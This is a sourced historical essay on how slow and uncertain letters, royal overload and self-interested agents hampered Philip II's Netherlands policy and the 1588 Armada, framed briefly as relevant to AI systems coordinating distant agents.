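# Communication Delay and Command Failure in Early Modern Wars, and What They Suggest About AI

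## How long did a message take, and why did that matter in war?

In the wars of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries, a government could direct a distant army or fleet only by letter, and a letter moved no faster than a horse or a sailing ship. Philip II of Spain (reigned 1556–98) relied on letters to rule an empire that reached from the Netherlands to Mexico and the Philippines. Two centuries later, British ministers in London relied on them to direct campaigns in North America, first against France and then against their own colonists. Philip's invasion fleet of 1588, the Armada, never landed an army in England. In 1781 a British army surrendered at Yorktown, Virginia, which effectively decided the American war.

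Orders often reached commanders after the situation had changed, so communication delay is an obvious explanation for both failures. There are other possible explanations, though, and Britain had won a war across the same ocean less than twenty years before Yorktown. The extent to which delay explains these failures also bears on whether a single AI system acting through many distant agents would run into the same trouble, even though its messages take only a fraction of a second.

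### Message times

The message time of a letter is the time it takes to go one way. The round trip includes the reply.

| Route | Usual message time | Fast and slow cases |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid to Brussels | about two weeks by fast courier | longer when civil war in France held up the post |
| Madrid to Mexico | several months | 50 to 190 days for the sea voyage alone |
| Madrid to Manila | about two years | up to five years for the round trip |
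| London to New York | about two months | 30 days (1769); 105 days (1776–77) |
| New York to London | about one month | 20 days (1774); 72 days (1756–57) |

The Brussels figure is a rule of thumb for a courier with relays of fresh horses. Weststeijn (2021), in *Empire in Fragments*, gives the range for the voyage to Central America and puts the voyage home at 90 to 259 days. Philip II died on 13 September 1598, and the news reached Mexico 150 days later, on 10 February 1599. *Manila and their agents in the court*, an essay on the seventeenth-century Philippines, gives three to five years for the round trip to Manila, and the figure in the table is simply half that.

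The rough figures for New York come from *Atlantic Crossing*, in which the historian Harold Selesky estimates that a British official could reasonably expect to wait four months for a reply from America. The dated crossings come from Olenkiewicz (2013), *British Packet Sailings Falmouth <> North America*, which he compiled from Lloyd's List and the newspapers. It covers the Post Office's mail ships, called packets, which sailed from Falmouth in Cornwall, so letters from London took some days longer. In 1777 the nine packets with a clear arrival date at New York took between 42 and 84 days, with a median of 48. Those that sailed straight home that year took 26 to 37 days.

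Westerly winds explain the difference between the two directions. Seasons also mattered, more for Spain than for Britain, because the Spanish crown organised its Atlantic traffic around two fleets a year. One usually left for Cartagena and Panama in spring and the other for Mexico in summer, and both wintered in the Caribbean before sailing home. A letter that missed the fleet might wait many months for the next, unless the crown sent it by *navío de aviso*, a small, fast ship for dispatches (letters between a government and its commanders or governors).

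British letters also waited in port. A Post Office notice, *United States, Barbados & Leeward Islands. Schedule*, posted on the Great Britain Philatelic Society's website, promised American mails once a month, on the first Wednesday. In 1757–58, three packet ships in a row stayed in New York for more than four months each before sailing home. After fighting began in 1775, American attacks on British ships ended the scheduled New York service, according to the USPCS, a society of postal historians.

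War slowed the mail in other ways. From 1779 the navy gathered supply ships into convoys, which moved at the speed of their slowest ship. One convoy left Britain on 19 July 1779 and reached New York on 22 September. Packets that sailed alone risked capture by privateers, private warships licensed to take enemy vessels. Olenkiewicz lists three packets that privateers captured in 1778. The May mail on one of them, the Le Despencer, was thrown overboard, the usual way to keep letters from an enemy. The June 1780 mail sank off Sandy Hook, close to New York.

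Governments guarded against lost letters by sending the same letter two or three times. Beaurepaire, Imbert-Pellissier and colleagues (2024), in their introduction to the volume *Distances XVIe–XVIIIe siècles*, list this as an ordinary technique of early modern rule, along with choosing between a quick route and a safe one. If one letter in ten were lost, the chance of losing both copies sent on separate ships would be about one in a hundred. But the surviving copy could be the slower one, and each extra copy gave the enemy another chance to read the message.

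### Why uncertainty did harm of its own

Fernand Braudel (1972), in *The Mediterranean and the Mediterranean World in the Age of Philip II*, discussed this problem under the heading "Distance, the First Enemy". For him, distance was unpredictable as well as slow to cross. Cruikshank (2015), in *Travel Times in the Philippines before 1898*, quotes him denying that distances were "fixed once and for all", since the same journey could have ten or a hundred lengths and nobody could know in advance which it would be. Caletrío (2015), in *Braudel, a mobilities scholar avant la lettre?*, highlights his related point that a state fought many struggles against distance at once. To follow Philip's work at his desk, a historian has to know which roads had regular post stages, where civil war was delaying the mail, and what detours money took on its way to the bankers. On the longest route, between Manila,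 Mexico City and Madrid, *L'empire du soleil couchant* (2025) finds no communication system in the proper sense, only people and routes that had to keep adapting.

Braudel also noticed that letters, even slow ones, travelled faster than anything else. Troops, guns and food took longer, so a table of message times gives the shortest delay that a commander waiting for help could hope for.

A minister can plan around a steady delay. If every letter to New York had taken exactly 48 days, London could have dated its orders accordingly and told two generals to move on the same morning. The real crossing times varied too much for that. Seven of the nine packets of 1777 crossed in seven weeks or less, so a plan that allowed seven weeks for one letter would have worked about seven times in nine. A plan that needed two letters to arrive on time, on different ships whose delays were independent, would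 have worked about 60 per cent of the time. Allowing twelve weeks would have covered all nine crossings, but in most cases it would have wasted five weeks of the campaigning season.

Letters also arrived out of order. The packet Mercury left Falmouth with the November mail on 25 November 1776 and reached New York on 10 March 1777. The Earl of Halifax left 59 days later but arrived on 9 March, so New York received the January letters a day before the November ones. Selesky warns in *Communication Time* that a British commander in chief could receive a counter-order before the order it cancelled.

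The order in which messages arrived affected what a government believed as well as what its commanders did. General Thomas Gage's report on the first fighting of the American war, at Lexington and Concord in April 1775, took about fifty days to reach London. The Massachusetts leaders sent their own account four days after Gage sent his, but their ship carried no cargo and arrived twelve days before his report. For nearly two weeks, London had only the rebels' account. The viceroy of Peru (the Spanish king's governor there) had a similar worry in 1636, when a printer in Lima asked to publish news from Europe that the viceroy had no means of checking. He gave permission, but insisted that printing the news gave it no more authority than it had when it arrived.

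Silence was also hard to interpret. When General William Howe evacuated Boston in March 1776, his newest dispatches from Britain were dated 22 October, nearly five months earlier. He could not tell whether the ministry had not written or whether its letters were still at sea or in enemy hands.

### One decision cycle

An order from the centre is the end of a longer sequence. Something happens at the front; the commander reports it; the report travels; ministers deliberate and write; the order travels back; the commander carries it out. Take a report that needs six weeks, a ministry that needs two and an order that needs eight:

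- Week 0: an enemy force appears, and the general writes home the same day.
- Week 6: the ministry reads his letter.
- Week 8: the ministry sends its order.
- Week 16: the general opens the order and begins to act on it.
- Week 22, at the earliest: the ministry learns that he has begun.

The order reaches the general 6 + 2 + 8 = 16 weeks after the event that prompted it. When the ministers decide, their information is eight weeks old, and they must also guess what the situation will be eight weeks later, when the order arrives. If they write every four weeks, they will send three more letters before they find out what became of the first, each time assuming that the earlier ones arrived and made sense.

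The figures are realistic. The packet times of 1777, with the same two weeks for deliberation, give a cycle of 82 to 135 days, or roughly twelve to nineteen weeks. Most of that was sailing time across the Atlantic, so ministers who answered immediately would have saved only two weeks in sixteen. Between Madrid and Brussels, deliberation made up a larger share of the cycle. With two weeks of travel each way and two weeks for deliberation, the cycle took six weeks. If the papers waited eight weeks for a decision, it took twelve. The workload of a king who insisted on reading everything himself could therefore matter as much as the speed of his couriers.

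Sixteen weeks is too long for a decision if the local situation changes sooner than that. An army that marches ten miles a day can cover more than a thousand miles in sixteen weeks, so an order to attack it at a named river crossing is worthless. An order to fortify a harbour, or to make Quebec the object of next year's campaign, may be as useful on arrival as when the minister signed it. A campaigning season of about six months left room for one full exchange between London and America and part of a second. Ministers could therefore choose a campaign's aims and the size of the force, but could hardly direct the campaign once it had started.

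The same comparison explains why the Armada belongs with the American wars. Spain fought that campaign in Europe, where letters between the people involved took days or weeks rather than months. The fleet sailed from Lisbon to the English Channel, where it was to join the Duke of Parma's army from Flanders. But a fleet in the Channel could gain or lose its position in an afternoon, so even a week was a very long time for a message to take. The Armada also shows more clearly than the Atlantic wars that two commanders may need to hear from each other more urgently than from their king.

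### Principals, agents and four causes of failure

Economists call the person who assigns a task the principal and the person who carries it out for them the agent. A king is the principal of his admiral, who is in turn the principal of his captains. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting the agent to serve the principal when the agent knows things the principal does not and may want something else. Distance makes both parts worse. The principal relies mainly on the agent's reports, which the agent writes with his own career, friends and quarrels in mind. Arndt Brendecke, a historian of Spanish colonial government whom Weststeijn quotes, wrote that the crown "was not sent information; instead, it was sent interests." Distance also protects the agent from correction, and Beaurepaire and colleagues describe commanders and viceroys who treated their remoteness as a space of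 freedom, where the crown could not immediately call them to order.

Tight control of agents was not enough, because someone had to deal with events that the letter writers could not foresee. Every government had to settle how much discretion to give its agents, meaning the authority to decide on the spot without asking first. Detailed orders kept the decision at the centre but made the commander act on information that was weeks or months old. General aims let him use what he could see for himself, but they also relied on his judgement and goodwill, and two commanders with such freedom could each choose sensibly and still end up in different places.

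Conditional orders, such as "withdraw if the French fleet appears, otherwise attack", were a compromise. They worked for the cases the minister had thought of, and they left the commander to judge whether the condition held. The government could also send out a viceroy or commander in chief with full powers over everyone in the region. He could settle disputes between his subordinates without sending them across the sea, so messages only had to travel to and from his headquarters. But his own mistakes went unchecked until the next fleet.

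When a campaign run this way failed, the cause might be delay, but it might equally be one of three other problems. The centre might be overloaded, so that letters arrived in good time but then sat unanswered. In *Governing the Spanish Empire from a Distance* (Hypotheses), Guillaume Gaudin counts eight councillors, two secretaries and around twenty employees on the seventeenth-century Council of the Indies, which handled the affairs of all Spanish America and the Philippines. The orders might be unclear or conflict with orders to somebody else, in which case faster delivery would not have helped. Or the commander might understand a timely order but choose not to follow it because he had aims of his own.

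One way to tell whether delay caused a failure is to ask what would have changed if every letter had arrived the day it was written. Delay was the cause if the commander would have acted differently and in time, but not if the papers would still have sat on the desk or the two generals would still have read their instructions in incompatible ways. The test is least decisive when an agent had aims of his own. Delay was the main reason for giving him discretion, which he could use for his own ends, so instant letters might have taken away his chance to pursue those aims without changing them.

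## Why was Philip II's government slow even when its couriers were fast?

Within Europe, Philip II had a very good postal service. A good courier could cover up to 185 kilometres a day, and the king often had European news well before his opponents, according to Macpherson (2000), a review of the historian Geoffrey Parker's book *The Grand Strategy of Philip II*. Couriers rode in relays because a horse could keep up nearly 15 kilometres an hour for only about an hour and a half. The Tassis family, who ran the posts for the Habsburgs, had promised Philip's grandfather to deliver letters from Brussels to Granada in fifteen days, or eighteen in winter, according to an article in the London Review of Books.

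Much of the delay came after the letters had arrived. People who wrote to Philip complained that he did not act on what they told him, and one of them said it was his "natural condition never to decide anything".

### How a letter became an order

A governor's letter usually went to a secretary at court, who passed it to the council responsible. The councillors discussed it and sent the king a written recommendation (a *consulta*). One of his private secretaries added a cover note, and Philip wrote his decision on it, often in the margin. A secretary then drew up the reply for him to sign. Letters addressed "to the king in his own hand" bypassed the councils and went straight to the private secretaries. Parker (2020) notes in *The Altamira Collection and the history of the Dutch Revolt* that the papers from a single exchange may now be in three cities, with the letter in Geneva, the cover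 note in London and the king's answer in Madrid or New York.

A paper could wait at any of these steps. After 1585 there were fourteen councils, some for a territory, such as the Council of the Indies, and others for a subject, such as war or finance. According to Macpherson, the councils had overlapping memberships, duplicated work and had no collective responsibility for overall strategy. They were also slow and suspicious of reform, according to an essay from Oxford University Press (2017). When two councils disagreed, the question went to the king.

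Philip preferred to do all this on paper. Bouza (2022), in *Un gobierno en cartas*, traces a general shift from spoken to written business in the sixteenth century. Kings travelled less and relied less on audiences, their territories had grown, and secretaries had made themselves the go-betweens for king and councils. Philip also had a personal reason, since his audiences often ended without a decision.

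The surviving papers give some idea of the volume of paperwork. One historian has transcribed 2,500 letters by Juan de Zúñiga, Philip's ambassador in Rome, about 2,000 of them from a three-year period, and counted as many as seventeen written on a single day. Not all of them were for the king, but Zúñiga was only one of his ambassadors. Parker describes tens of thousands of notes in Philip's own hand. Half of one volume of the notes between the king and his secretary Mateo Vázquez fills 436 printed pages in a modern edition, and the same private archive once held at least a hundred similar volumes. If the others were as full, they would come to about 87,000 printed pages, or between five and six for every day of Philip's reign, not counting the letters and reports that the notes were about.

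Some of the business Philip handled was very small. More than 700 notes from 1560 to 1568 survive between him and Pedro de Hoyo, the secretary who looked after the royal palaces and forests. Eight of them, from January and February 1567, concern a man who was trying to make gold at a furnace in Hoyo's house. Hoyo hoped the gold would help pay for the army Philip was about to send to the Netherlands. Philip was doubtful, but he answered the notes.

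### The Netherlands letters of 1565 and 1566

Philip's half-sister, Margaret of Parma, governed the Netherlands for him from Brussels. Their letters on religious policy, printed in English in *Texts concerning the Revolt of the Netherlands* (Kossmann and Mellink, 1974), show fairly exactly where the delays arose.

Margaret wrote to Philip on 22 July 1565 about how to deal with heresy. He answered 87 days later, on 17 October. He refused to soften the edicts against heretics and told her that consulting more councils would be "a considerable waste of time since my mind is made up". Kossmann and Mellink note that his letter arrived in early November, but the provincial authorities did not learn of it until 18 December. Couriers account for about a month of the 149 days the whole exchange took. Margaret's letter had spent some ten weeks at court, and Philip's reply spent another six in Brussels.

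A league of nobles responded with a petition to end the inquisition and suspend the edicts.

| Date in 1566 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 April | The nobles present their petition to Margaret |
| 4 May | Margaret writes to Philip that two noblemen, the marquis of Bergen and the baron of Montigny, will explain further |
| 6 May | Philip writes to Margaret, before he has seen her letter |
| 29 May | Margaret writes again; Montigny brings this letter and a copy of the first |
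| 21 June and 7 July | Margaret sends further reports of the growing disorder |
| 19 July | Margaret writes about a proposal to summon the States General, the assembly of all the provinces |
| 31 July | Philip writes his decision; Margaret's letter of 19 July arrives before he closes it |
| 10 August | Crowds begin to destroy images in churches, starting at Steenvoorde in Flanders |
| About 12 August | Philip's decision reaches Brussels |

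Two of these letters, Margaret's of 19 July and Philip's of 31 July, each took at most twelve days to arrive. At that speed, a courier could carry a question to Spain and an answer back in 24 days. The nobles waited 129 days for their answer, so travel at courier speed accounts for less than a fifth of the delay.

Brussels caused some of the remaining delay. Montigny carried Margaret's letter of 4 May, but he presumably left no earlier than 29 May, since he also carried a letter she dated that day. A courier who left on 29 May could have reached Spain by 10 June, yet Philip did not write until seven weeks after that.

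Philip explained why in his reply. Margaret had promised that the two envoys would tell him more, and she had asked for advice in the provinces. He therefore felt that he "neither should nor could take a decision" without them, although less than a year earlier he had dismissed further consultation as a waste of time. Montigny arrived without all the papers. Bergen fell ill on the way and sent his papers on from his sickbed, but the advice was not among them. Philip waited until then to order his ministers to examine what he had.

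Philip's answer settled less than Margaret needed. He agreed that the inquisition could cease, because the new bishops could now do its work. He was willing to moderate the edicts, but she had to send him a new proposal first, which meant at least another 24 days on the road. He allowed a general pardon on conditions but forbade the States General to meet. Meanwhile, he had a notary draw up a secret statement that the concessions had been extorted from him and did not bind his conscience.

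If letters had arrived the day they were written, and Philip had taken just as long to decide, his answer would have reached Brussels around 19 July, three weeks before the first attack on a church. So message time mattered, but he could have gained the same three weeks with the couriers he had by deciding sooner. An earlier answer might not have prevented the violence, however. Philip himself doubted that moderate concessions would satisfy people who wanted complete religious freedom, and he did not intend to be bound by the ones he made.

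The image-breaking was about two days old when the letter arrived, and it went on for several weeks. The nineteenth-century American historian John Lothrop Motley wrote in *Rise of the Dutch Republic, 1566* as if it had ended before the letter came.

### Overload, and what Philip tried to do about it

Parker attributes delays like these to information overload. According to Carr's summary of the argument in *Managing a global empire* (1998), so much information crossed Philip's desk that he could neither form a coherent strategy nor leave his lieutenants to carry one out. He reacted to each crisis as it came and neglected news that did not fit a plan he had already made. Philip himself once complained that under the burden of business "I do not know what I am saying or doing".

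A small excess of work can cause long delays. Suppose forty papers reach the king each day and he can settle thirty-eight. After a year, 730 papers are waiting, which is about nineteen days' work. A new paper that waits its turn will then spend longer on his desk than it spent on the road from Brussels. Faster couriers would deliver it a little earlier but would not shorten the queue.

Philip knew he had a problem and, according to Macpherson, tried four remedies: delegation, setting priorities, condensing papers and abbreviating them. His insistence on taking every important decision in person limited each of them.

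Philip delegated some work to *juntas*, committees set up for a particular purpose, which the crown used alongside the councils from his reign onwards. After he took over Portugal in 1580, he added the Junta de Noche, or night committee. *La Junta de Noche y el gobierno de la monarquía* (Solero Perea, 2025) describes it as a kind of private council to advise him on governing his territories. A small committee could agree on its advice faster than a council and could spare the king some reading, but he still had to answer that advice.

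Philip could have saved more time by letting other people decide, but he found that hard. A biographical note from the Pitts Theology Library describes his almost pathological suspicion of even his ablest servants, including Margaret and the Duke of Alba. The Herald's review of *Imprudent King*, Parker's later biography, quotes a complaint from 1584 that Philip wanted to see and do everything himself, "busying himself with so many petty details" that he had no time for what mattered most. *Obsessive compulsive armada* (Redworth, 2016), another review of the book, mentions that he spent days redrafting a memorandum.

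Summaries reduced Philip's reading, but they gave more power to the secretaries, who chose what to leave out. They were also of little use to him because he wanted the full file before deciding. In July 1566 he could recite Margaret's arguments point by point, but he had still waited weeks for the missing papers.

Setting priorities worked no better. Reading urgent papers first made the others wait longer, and in an empire at war on several fronts, those could quickly become urgent too. Macpherson argues that Philip knew he could not do everything at once but did not see that many things had to be done simultaneously. In the early 1560s Philip put the Mediterranean first, and the situation in the Netherlands worsened in the meantime.

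Philip did have a serious argument for keeping decisions at the centre. He believed that a commander might understand his own region but that only the king could see the whole. Money he spent fighting the Ottoman Turks was not available for the Netherlands. Alba thought the Dutch heretics were the more important enemy, his rivals at court disagreed, and neither side could settle the matter alone. It was reasonable for Philip to decide such questions himself, but he didn't need to supervise the forests as well to do so.

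### Could anyone have done the job?

Parker also defends the king. He argues that some of the delays were deliberate decisions to do nothing, and that Philip reviewed his choices and voiced doubts about them, which a merely inefficient bureaucrat would not have done. He thinks it would have taken a genius to cope with everything Philip faced. Redworth describes Parker's question as whether Philip was a bad craftsman or had a broken loom.

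Macpherson finds this too generous. Elizabeth I of England and James VI of Scotland also put off decisions, and he considers such delay poor monarchy whoever is responsible. The comparison weakens the overload thesis too, because Elizabeth and James ruled far smaller realms. If they hesitated in the same way, the volume of paper cannot be the whole explanation. The letters of 1566 also count against it, since Philip wrote that he was waiting for more papers from Margaret, not that he was too busy to read them. But he was writing to the sister he had kept waiting, so he had reason to make the delay sound considered.

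Henry Kamen, another biographer, holds the king much less responsible. He argues that Philip was "never at any time in adequate control of events" and so cannot be blamed for most of what happened in his reign. The reviewer of Kamen's *Philip of Spain* in The New York Review of Books objects that the advice may have come from ministers, but the decisions were Philip's own. Kamen himself credits the king with a remarkable ability to change his policies and advisers when he needed to. The review also quotes Philip on how few people he had to help him and his wish that they would be "helpers rather than obstructors".

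### Agents who did not want what the king wanted

The Duke of Alba, who governed the Netherlands from 1567 to 1573, sometimes obstructed Philip. Around 1570 Philip began to consider removing Elizabeth from the English throne, and he left the English problem to Alba. The Ridolfi Plot of 1570–71 was a plan to overthrow her with the help of Alba's troops from the Netherlands. In Macpherson's account, Alba disagreed with the king's policy and sabotaged it, and after the plot failed he even thought Elizabeth's more aggressive stance towards Spain was justified.

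Faster letters would have let Philip press Alba harder, but they would not have changed Alba's mind. A letter and its answer already took only about a month. Alba's resistance was a principal-agent problem, but it is less clear that it damaged the king's interests. Alba needed the same troops to hold down a rebellious country, and Macpherson describes Philip as out of touch with northern Europe and short of good information about England. From Madrid, Philip could have trouble telling whether an agent disobeyed because he knew better or because he had other aims.

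Replacing an agent was also slow. On 30 January 1573 Philip wrote to Luis de Requesens, then governor of Milan, to persuade him to take over the Netherlands. Philip called the revolt the most important business he had ever had or could have. Requesens did not want the job, so Philip wrote again in April, June, August and October, with what Parker calls a combination of bribes and threats. Requesens took up his post late in the year, and by February 1574 he was begging to be recalled.

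### Did the king know what was happening?

In his book *The Empirical Empire*, the historian Brendecke disagrees with the overload explanation, which implies that Philip had the information he needed somewhere among his papers. Brendecke wrote that informants sent the crown interests rather than information. According to Padrón's (2023) review, *Empirical Empire*, Brendecke holds that distance did harm mainly by forcing the king to rely on these informants, and only secondarily by slowing the mail.

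The crown responded by collecting reports from people who would denounce each other. Brendecke calls this the "vigilant triangle", with the king at the top and two rival subjects at the base. If an official in Mexico hid his corruption, a local priest might report it, and the official might report the priest in turn. The king could then compare their stories. This failed if the two made a bargain or if one of them controlled what reached the court, because the king then saw only what suited them.

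Juan de Ovando, president of the Council of the Indies from 1571 to 1575, tried to break local people's hold on information by systematically collecting facts, with the aim of *entera noticia*, or complete knowledge. New laws ordered officials to compile all the information they could about the geography, history, population and law of the American territories, and the *Relaciones Geográficas* gathered descriptions from the localities. The council would store the results, keep them up to date and consult them when it made decisions. Brendecke thinks that the effort mostly failed because the monarchy lacked the resources for it and still depended on the same local people for information. The project asserted the king's right to know, but he and his council still knew very little. Philip nevertheless told the Armada's first commander to follow instructions exactly because the king had "complete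 information on the present state of affairs in all areas".

Parker's and Brendecke's explanations overlap, since Brendecke also thinks the council collected more paper than it could process. But they imply different remedies. More clerks, or a king who delegated more, would have relieved the overload. Neither these changes nor faster couriers would have made governors' reports more honest.

Brendecke also argues that Spanish rule in America could function without good knowledge. Colonists competed for the king's favour, and he kept them dependent on him by judging their disputes and rewarding those he trusted. Rafael Nieto-Bello, a historian writing for Not Even Past, admires the argument but suspects that Brendecke judges the projects too much by the gap between their aims and their results. He also thinks Brendecke leaves little room for the Indigenous, African and mixed-race people who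 knew their own localities well and helped to produce the knowledge, sometimes by cooperating rather than competing.

The argument fits the Netherlands less well than America, because Philip was not always badly informed about the Netherlands. He does seem to have been in 1566, when he told Margaret that he could not understand how the trouble had started, since he had heard of no cruel executions. But in 1574 Requesens was sending him bleak reports, and assured an ally in Madrid that they were no exaggeration and that the situation was in fact much worse. That same year Philip wrote that he was trembling at what the next post from Flanders would bring. After Requesens died in 1576, officials in Antwerp burned thirty of Philip's letters to him and forty-one drafts of Requesens's replies, on the king's orders. One of Requesens's executors explained that he had written too plainly for the papers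 to be kept.

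## Why did the Spanish Armada and Parma's army never meet?

Philip II also planned his invasion of England by letter. Parker, in *Why the Armada failed*, notes that the king never called his senior commanders together to discuss it or invited them to raise their doubts. The plan required a fleet from Lisbon to meet an army in Flanders, a thousand sea miles away. On 6 August 1588 the fleet anchored off Calais, 25 miles from Dunkirk, where part of the army was waiting. (Dates here are New Style, ten days ahead of English records of the time.) The fleet stayed for about thirty hours, but the army never left port.

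### Two plans become one

Philip decided on a full invasion of England in October 1585, after Francis Drake had plundered the coast of Galicia with Queen Elizabeth's authority. Philip asked two men how to do it. The Marquis of Santa Cruz, a senior admiral, replied in March 1586 with a plan for an invasion by sea. A fleet from Spain would attack southern Ireland in the summer of 1587 to draw English forces away from the Channel. About two months later, the fleet would attack the English south coast.

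The Duke of Parma, who commanded Philip's army in the Netherlands, proposed a surprise crossing instead. He wanted to load 30,000 men onto barges in the Flemish ports, reach Kent in twelve hours and march on London within a week. Only one paragraph of his proposal dealt with help from Spain. It suggested that Santa Cruz might bring the fleet to rescue the army if it got stuck in Kent.

Parker considers both plans feasible. In July 1586 Philip combined them. The fleet would still go to Ireland and then to south-east England. Once it entered the English Channel, Parma's men would board their barges and cross to Kent under its protection. The fleet would also bring Parma more troops and the siege guns he lacked.

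Parma's barges had been safe only as long as nobody expected them. The combined plan gave them a great fleet as an escort, but its approach up the Channel would alert the English and Dutch warships, so the barges would now need that protection. The plan also made each commander depend on the other to act at the right moment.

In 1587 Drake attacked Cadiz and then sailed for the Azores, which forced Santa Cruz to stay at sea protecting the treasure ships until 25 September, too late to invade that year. Spain had also lost the advantage of surprise, partly because cardinals in Rome had leaked the fleet's target. Philip dropped the attack on Ireland, enlarged the fleet and ordered it to sail straight to the Channel to join Parma. Santa Cruz died in February 1588, and the king replaced him with the Duke of Medina Sidonia, who had tried to decline the command because he thought the force too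 small.

### What the orders left open

Philip had already outlined his orders in January, when Santa Cruz was still alive. They appear in British History Online's *Simancas*, an 1899 English-language edition of papers from the Spanish archives. The fleet was to go directly to "join hands" with Parma. The admiral should not look for the English fleet, but he could fight if it followed him or met him near the mouth of the Channel. If it was waiting off the cape at Margate, in Kent, he could attack only if he had no other way to secure Parma's passage. He would then lend Parma 6,000 Spanish soldiers and hold the mouth of the Thames. He needed Parma's agreement for everything except fighting at sea.

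Medina Sidonia's orders that spring followed the same lines. He told Parma in a letter of 10 June, among the June papers on British History Online, that the king had ordered him not to turn aside, to clear the way if anyone blocked it, and to report when he reached the English coast so that "your Excellency may bring out your fleet". According to another calendar on the same site, the Venetian ambassador in Spain heard similarly that Medina Sidonia was to sail to the Channel, fight if attacked, support Parma's crossing and give him up to 6,000 men if he needed them.

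The orders did not settle where the two forces would meet. Margate is about fifty miles from Dunkirk, so a fleet there could not protect boats leaving a Flemish harbour. On the day of his first battle in the Channel, Medina Sidonia was still asking Parma where to wait.

Nor did they say who would drive off the Dutch, whose shallow-draught warships blockaded Parma's ports. Parma's boats could not get past these warships without an escort. He had warned the king in January that "four warships could sink every boat we have". But Medina Sidonia's large ships risked running onto the shoals if they came close enough to escort the boats out.

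The January orders covered a voyage without a battle and a voyage with a victory, including the losses the fleet might suffer in winning. They included no instructions for what to do if the English fleet was still undefeated when the Spanish reached the straits. Philip warned Medina Sidonia that the English would keep their distance and rely on their guns, but Parker notes that he gave no advice on how to respond. Macpherson also criticises Philip for leaving the duke neither latitude nor a contingency plan.

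The two commanders also understood the promise of 6,000 soldiers differently. In a letter of 13 May, Parma took it as certain and was sorry not to get more. Medina Sidonia wrote to the king on 28 May that his decision about the soldiers would depend on the enemy's strength (both letters are on British History Online). His advisers wanted to break up the English fleet before anyone landed.

### How long the letters took

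The fleet left Lisbon at the end of May with 130 ships. Storms forced it into Corunna in June, where it stayed until 22 July. The Historical Association's *The Armada Campaigns of 1588* counts 124 ships at the mouth of the Channel.

Letters on British History Online show that Parma and Medina Sidonia each lacked news of the other in July. On 18 July Parma complained that he had no news of the fleet. Three days later he reported that an English peace negotiator had told him the fleet was at Corunna. On 30 July Medina Sidonia wrote to the king that he was "groping in the dark" and astonished to have heard nothing from Parma for so long.

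On 7 August Parma wrote to Philip, listing the dates on which he had received Medina Sidonia's letters. Most of the table below comes from that list and from the other August letters on British History Online.

| Sent | From and to | Received | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Medina Sidonia, in the Atlantic, to Parma | 2 August | The fleet has left Corunna; its position |
| 31 July and 1 August | Medina Sidonia, off Plymouth and Portland, to Parma | 5 August | The English are attacking his rear; he asks for pilots and wants to know where to wait |
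| 3 August | Parma to Medina Sidonia | by 7 August | A reply, carried by the officer who had brought the letter of 25 July |
| 4 August | Medina Sidonia, off the Isle of Wight, to Parma | night of 6 August | He needs powder and shot; Parma should get ready to come out and meet him |
| 6 August | Medina Sidonia, off Calais, to Parma | 7 August | He is at anchor with the English close by; if Parma cannot bring his whole fleet, he should send 40 or 50 flyboats (small, fast ships) |
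| 7 August | Medina Sidonia, off Calais, to Parma | probably 9 August | The fleet urgently needs a port and cannot keep cruising |
| 7 August | Philip, near Madrid, to Medina Sidonia | too late to be of use | He advises entering the Thames |

Messages to Parma took eight days at first, then four, two and finally one as the fleet came closer. But the fleet's situation was changing faster than that. On 6 August Medina Sidonia wrote that he had not received even an acknowledgement of any of his letters. Parma's reply, dated 3 August, reached him by 7 August.

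Parker's dates are slightly different. He has the courier of 31 July reaching Parma early on 6 August, whereas Parma's list has the 5th. He has the messenger from Calais arriving on the evening of the 7th, which is compatible with the list because it gives no hour. Parma's troops needed 48 hours to embark, and he told Philip that he had ordered them to start when the courier of 31 July arrived. That left them between two and three days before the English attacked the anchored fleet by Parma's dating, but slightly less than the two they needed by Parker's.

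Most of Parma's men boarded on 8 August or later. On 7 August he wrote that boarding had begun and would soon be complete, but the next day he admitted that officers from the fleet had found the men still ashore. By his account, 16,000 boarded at Nieuport on 8 August. A Spanish narrative of the campaign, among the mid-August papers on British History Online, dates the boarding to the 9th at Nieuport and the 10th at Dunkirk.

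The fleet had gone before Parma's army was ready to sail. It anchored off Calais on the afternoon of 6 August, and late on 7 August the English sent eight burning ships toward it on the wind and tide. The Spanish captains cut their anchor cables and scattered. On 8 August the English fought them at close range off Gravelines, on the Flemish coast, and a gale then drove them north. Even if Parma had heard of the fleet's arrival at Calais the moment it anchored, and had started loading at once, his men would not have been ready until the afternoon of 8 August, more than half a day after the fireship attack.

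Philip's letter of 7 August was even less use to Medina Sidonia. A fast courier would have needed ten days or more just to reach Brussels, and the English attacked the anchorage that same night. The king's latest news placed the fleet near the mouth of the Channel on 27 July. He recommended that it enter the Thames, which he thought would force the English to keep an army on each bank, and he asked for "almost hourly" reports. He left the decision to Medina Sidonia and Parma together, although they could not consult each other in time.

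Philip's later letters were even more out of touch with events. On 18 August he urged Medina Sidonia to follow up a victory that had never happened. His ambassador in Paris had reported it on the strength of a letter from Rouen. On 3 September, in a letter published on British History Online, Philip told Medina Sidonia to follow Parma's instructions if the fleet could still help Parma. The same day Medina Sidonia wrote from 58 degrees north, on his way home round Scotland. He had counted 95 ships, food was short and many of his men were dying.

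### Two commanders with different plans

The two commanders had disagreed about their parts in the plan since June. In his letter of 10 June, Medina Sidonia asked Parma to come out and meet him as soon as the messenger, Captain Moresin, arrived. Moresin reached Parma by 22 June, and Parma wrote to Philip that day that he could not, because his boats were small, low and flat, built for rivers. They could not survive the slightest storm, and any armed English or Dutch ship could easily destroy them. He reminded Philip that the boats' weakness was one of the main reasons for sending the fleet. He wrote that he would have worried that Medina Sidonia might be relying on his boats, but he trusted that the king's orders had been too clear to allow such a mistake.

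Parma said he would send Moresin straight back with an explanation. Medina Sidonia does not seem to have received it, because on 30 July he feared that Moresin's boat was lost. That day he told Philip the plan as he understood it. He would wait off the Isle of Wight until he heard from Parma, since the Flemish coast had no harbour for his ships. Parma would then sail out when the Armada arrived, "without causing me to wait a minute".

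On 4 August, Medina Sidonia was off the Isle of Wight, under English fire and worried about his ammunition. He did not wait there, and told Parma that he expected to be on the Flemish coast very soon. On 6 August he asked Parma for the flyboats. The next day he urged Parma to come out before the spring tides ended, because he believed the boats could not leave harbour without them. Parma noted on the letter that this applied to only a few boats, and that he had never thought of waiting for the tides.

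Parma told Philip on 7 August that he could not come out with his boats to join the fleet, saying it "must be perfectly clear that this is not feasible". A day later he wrote that Medina Sidonia would agree if fully informed. Each duke expected the other to do the fighting needed for them to meet.

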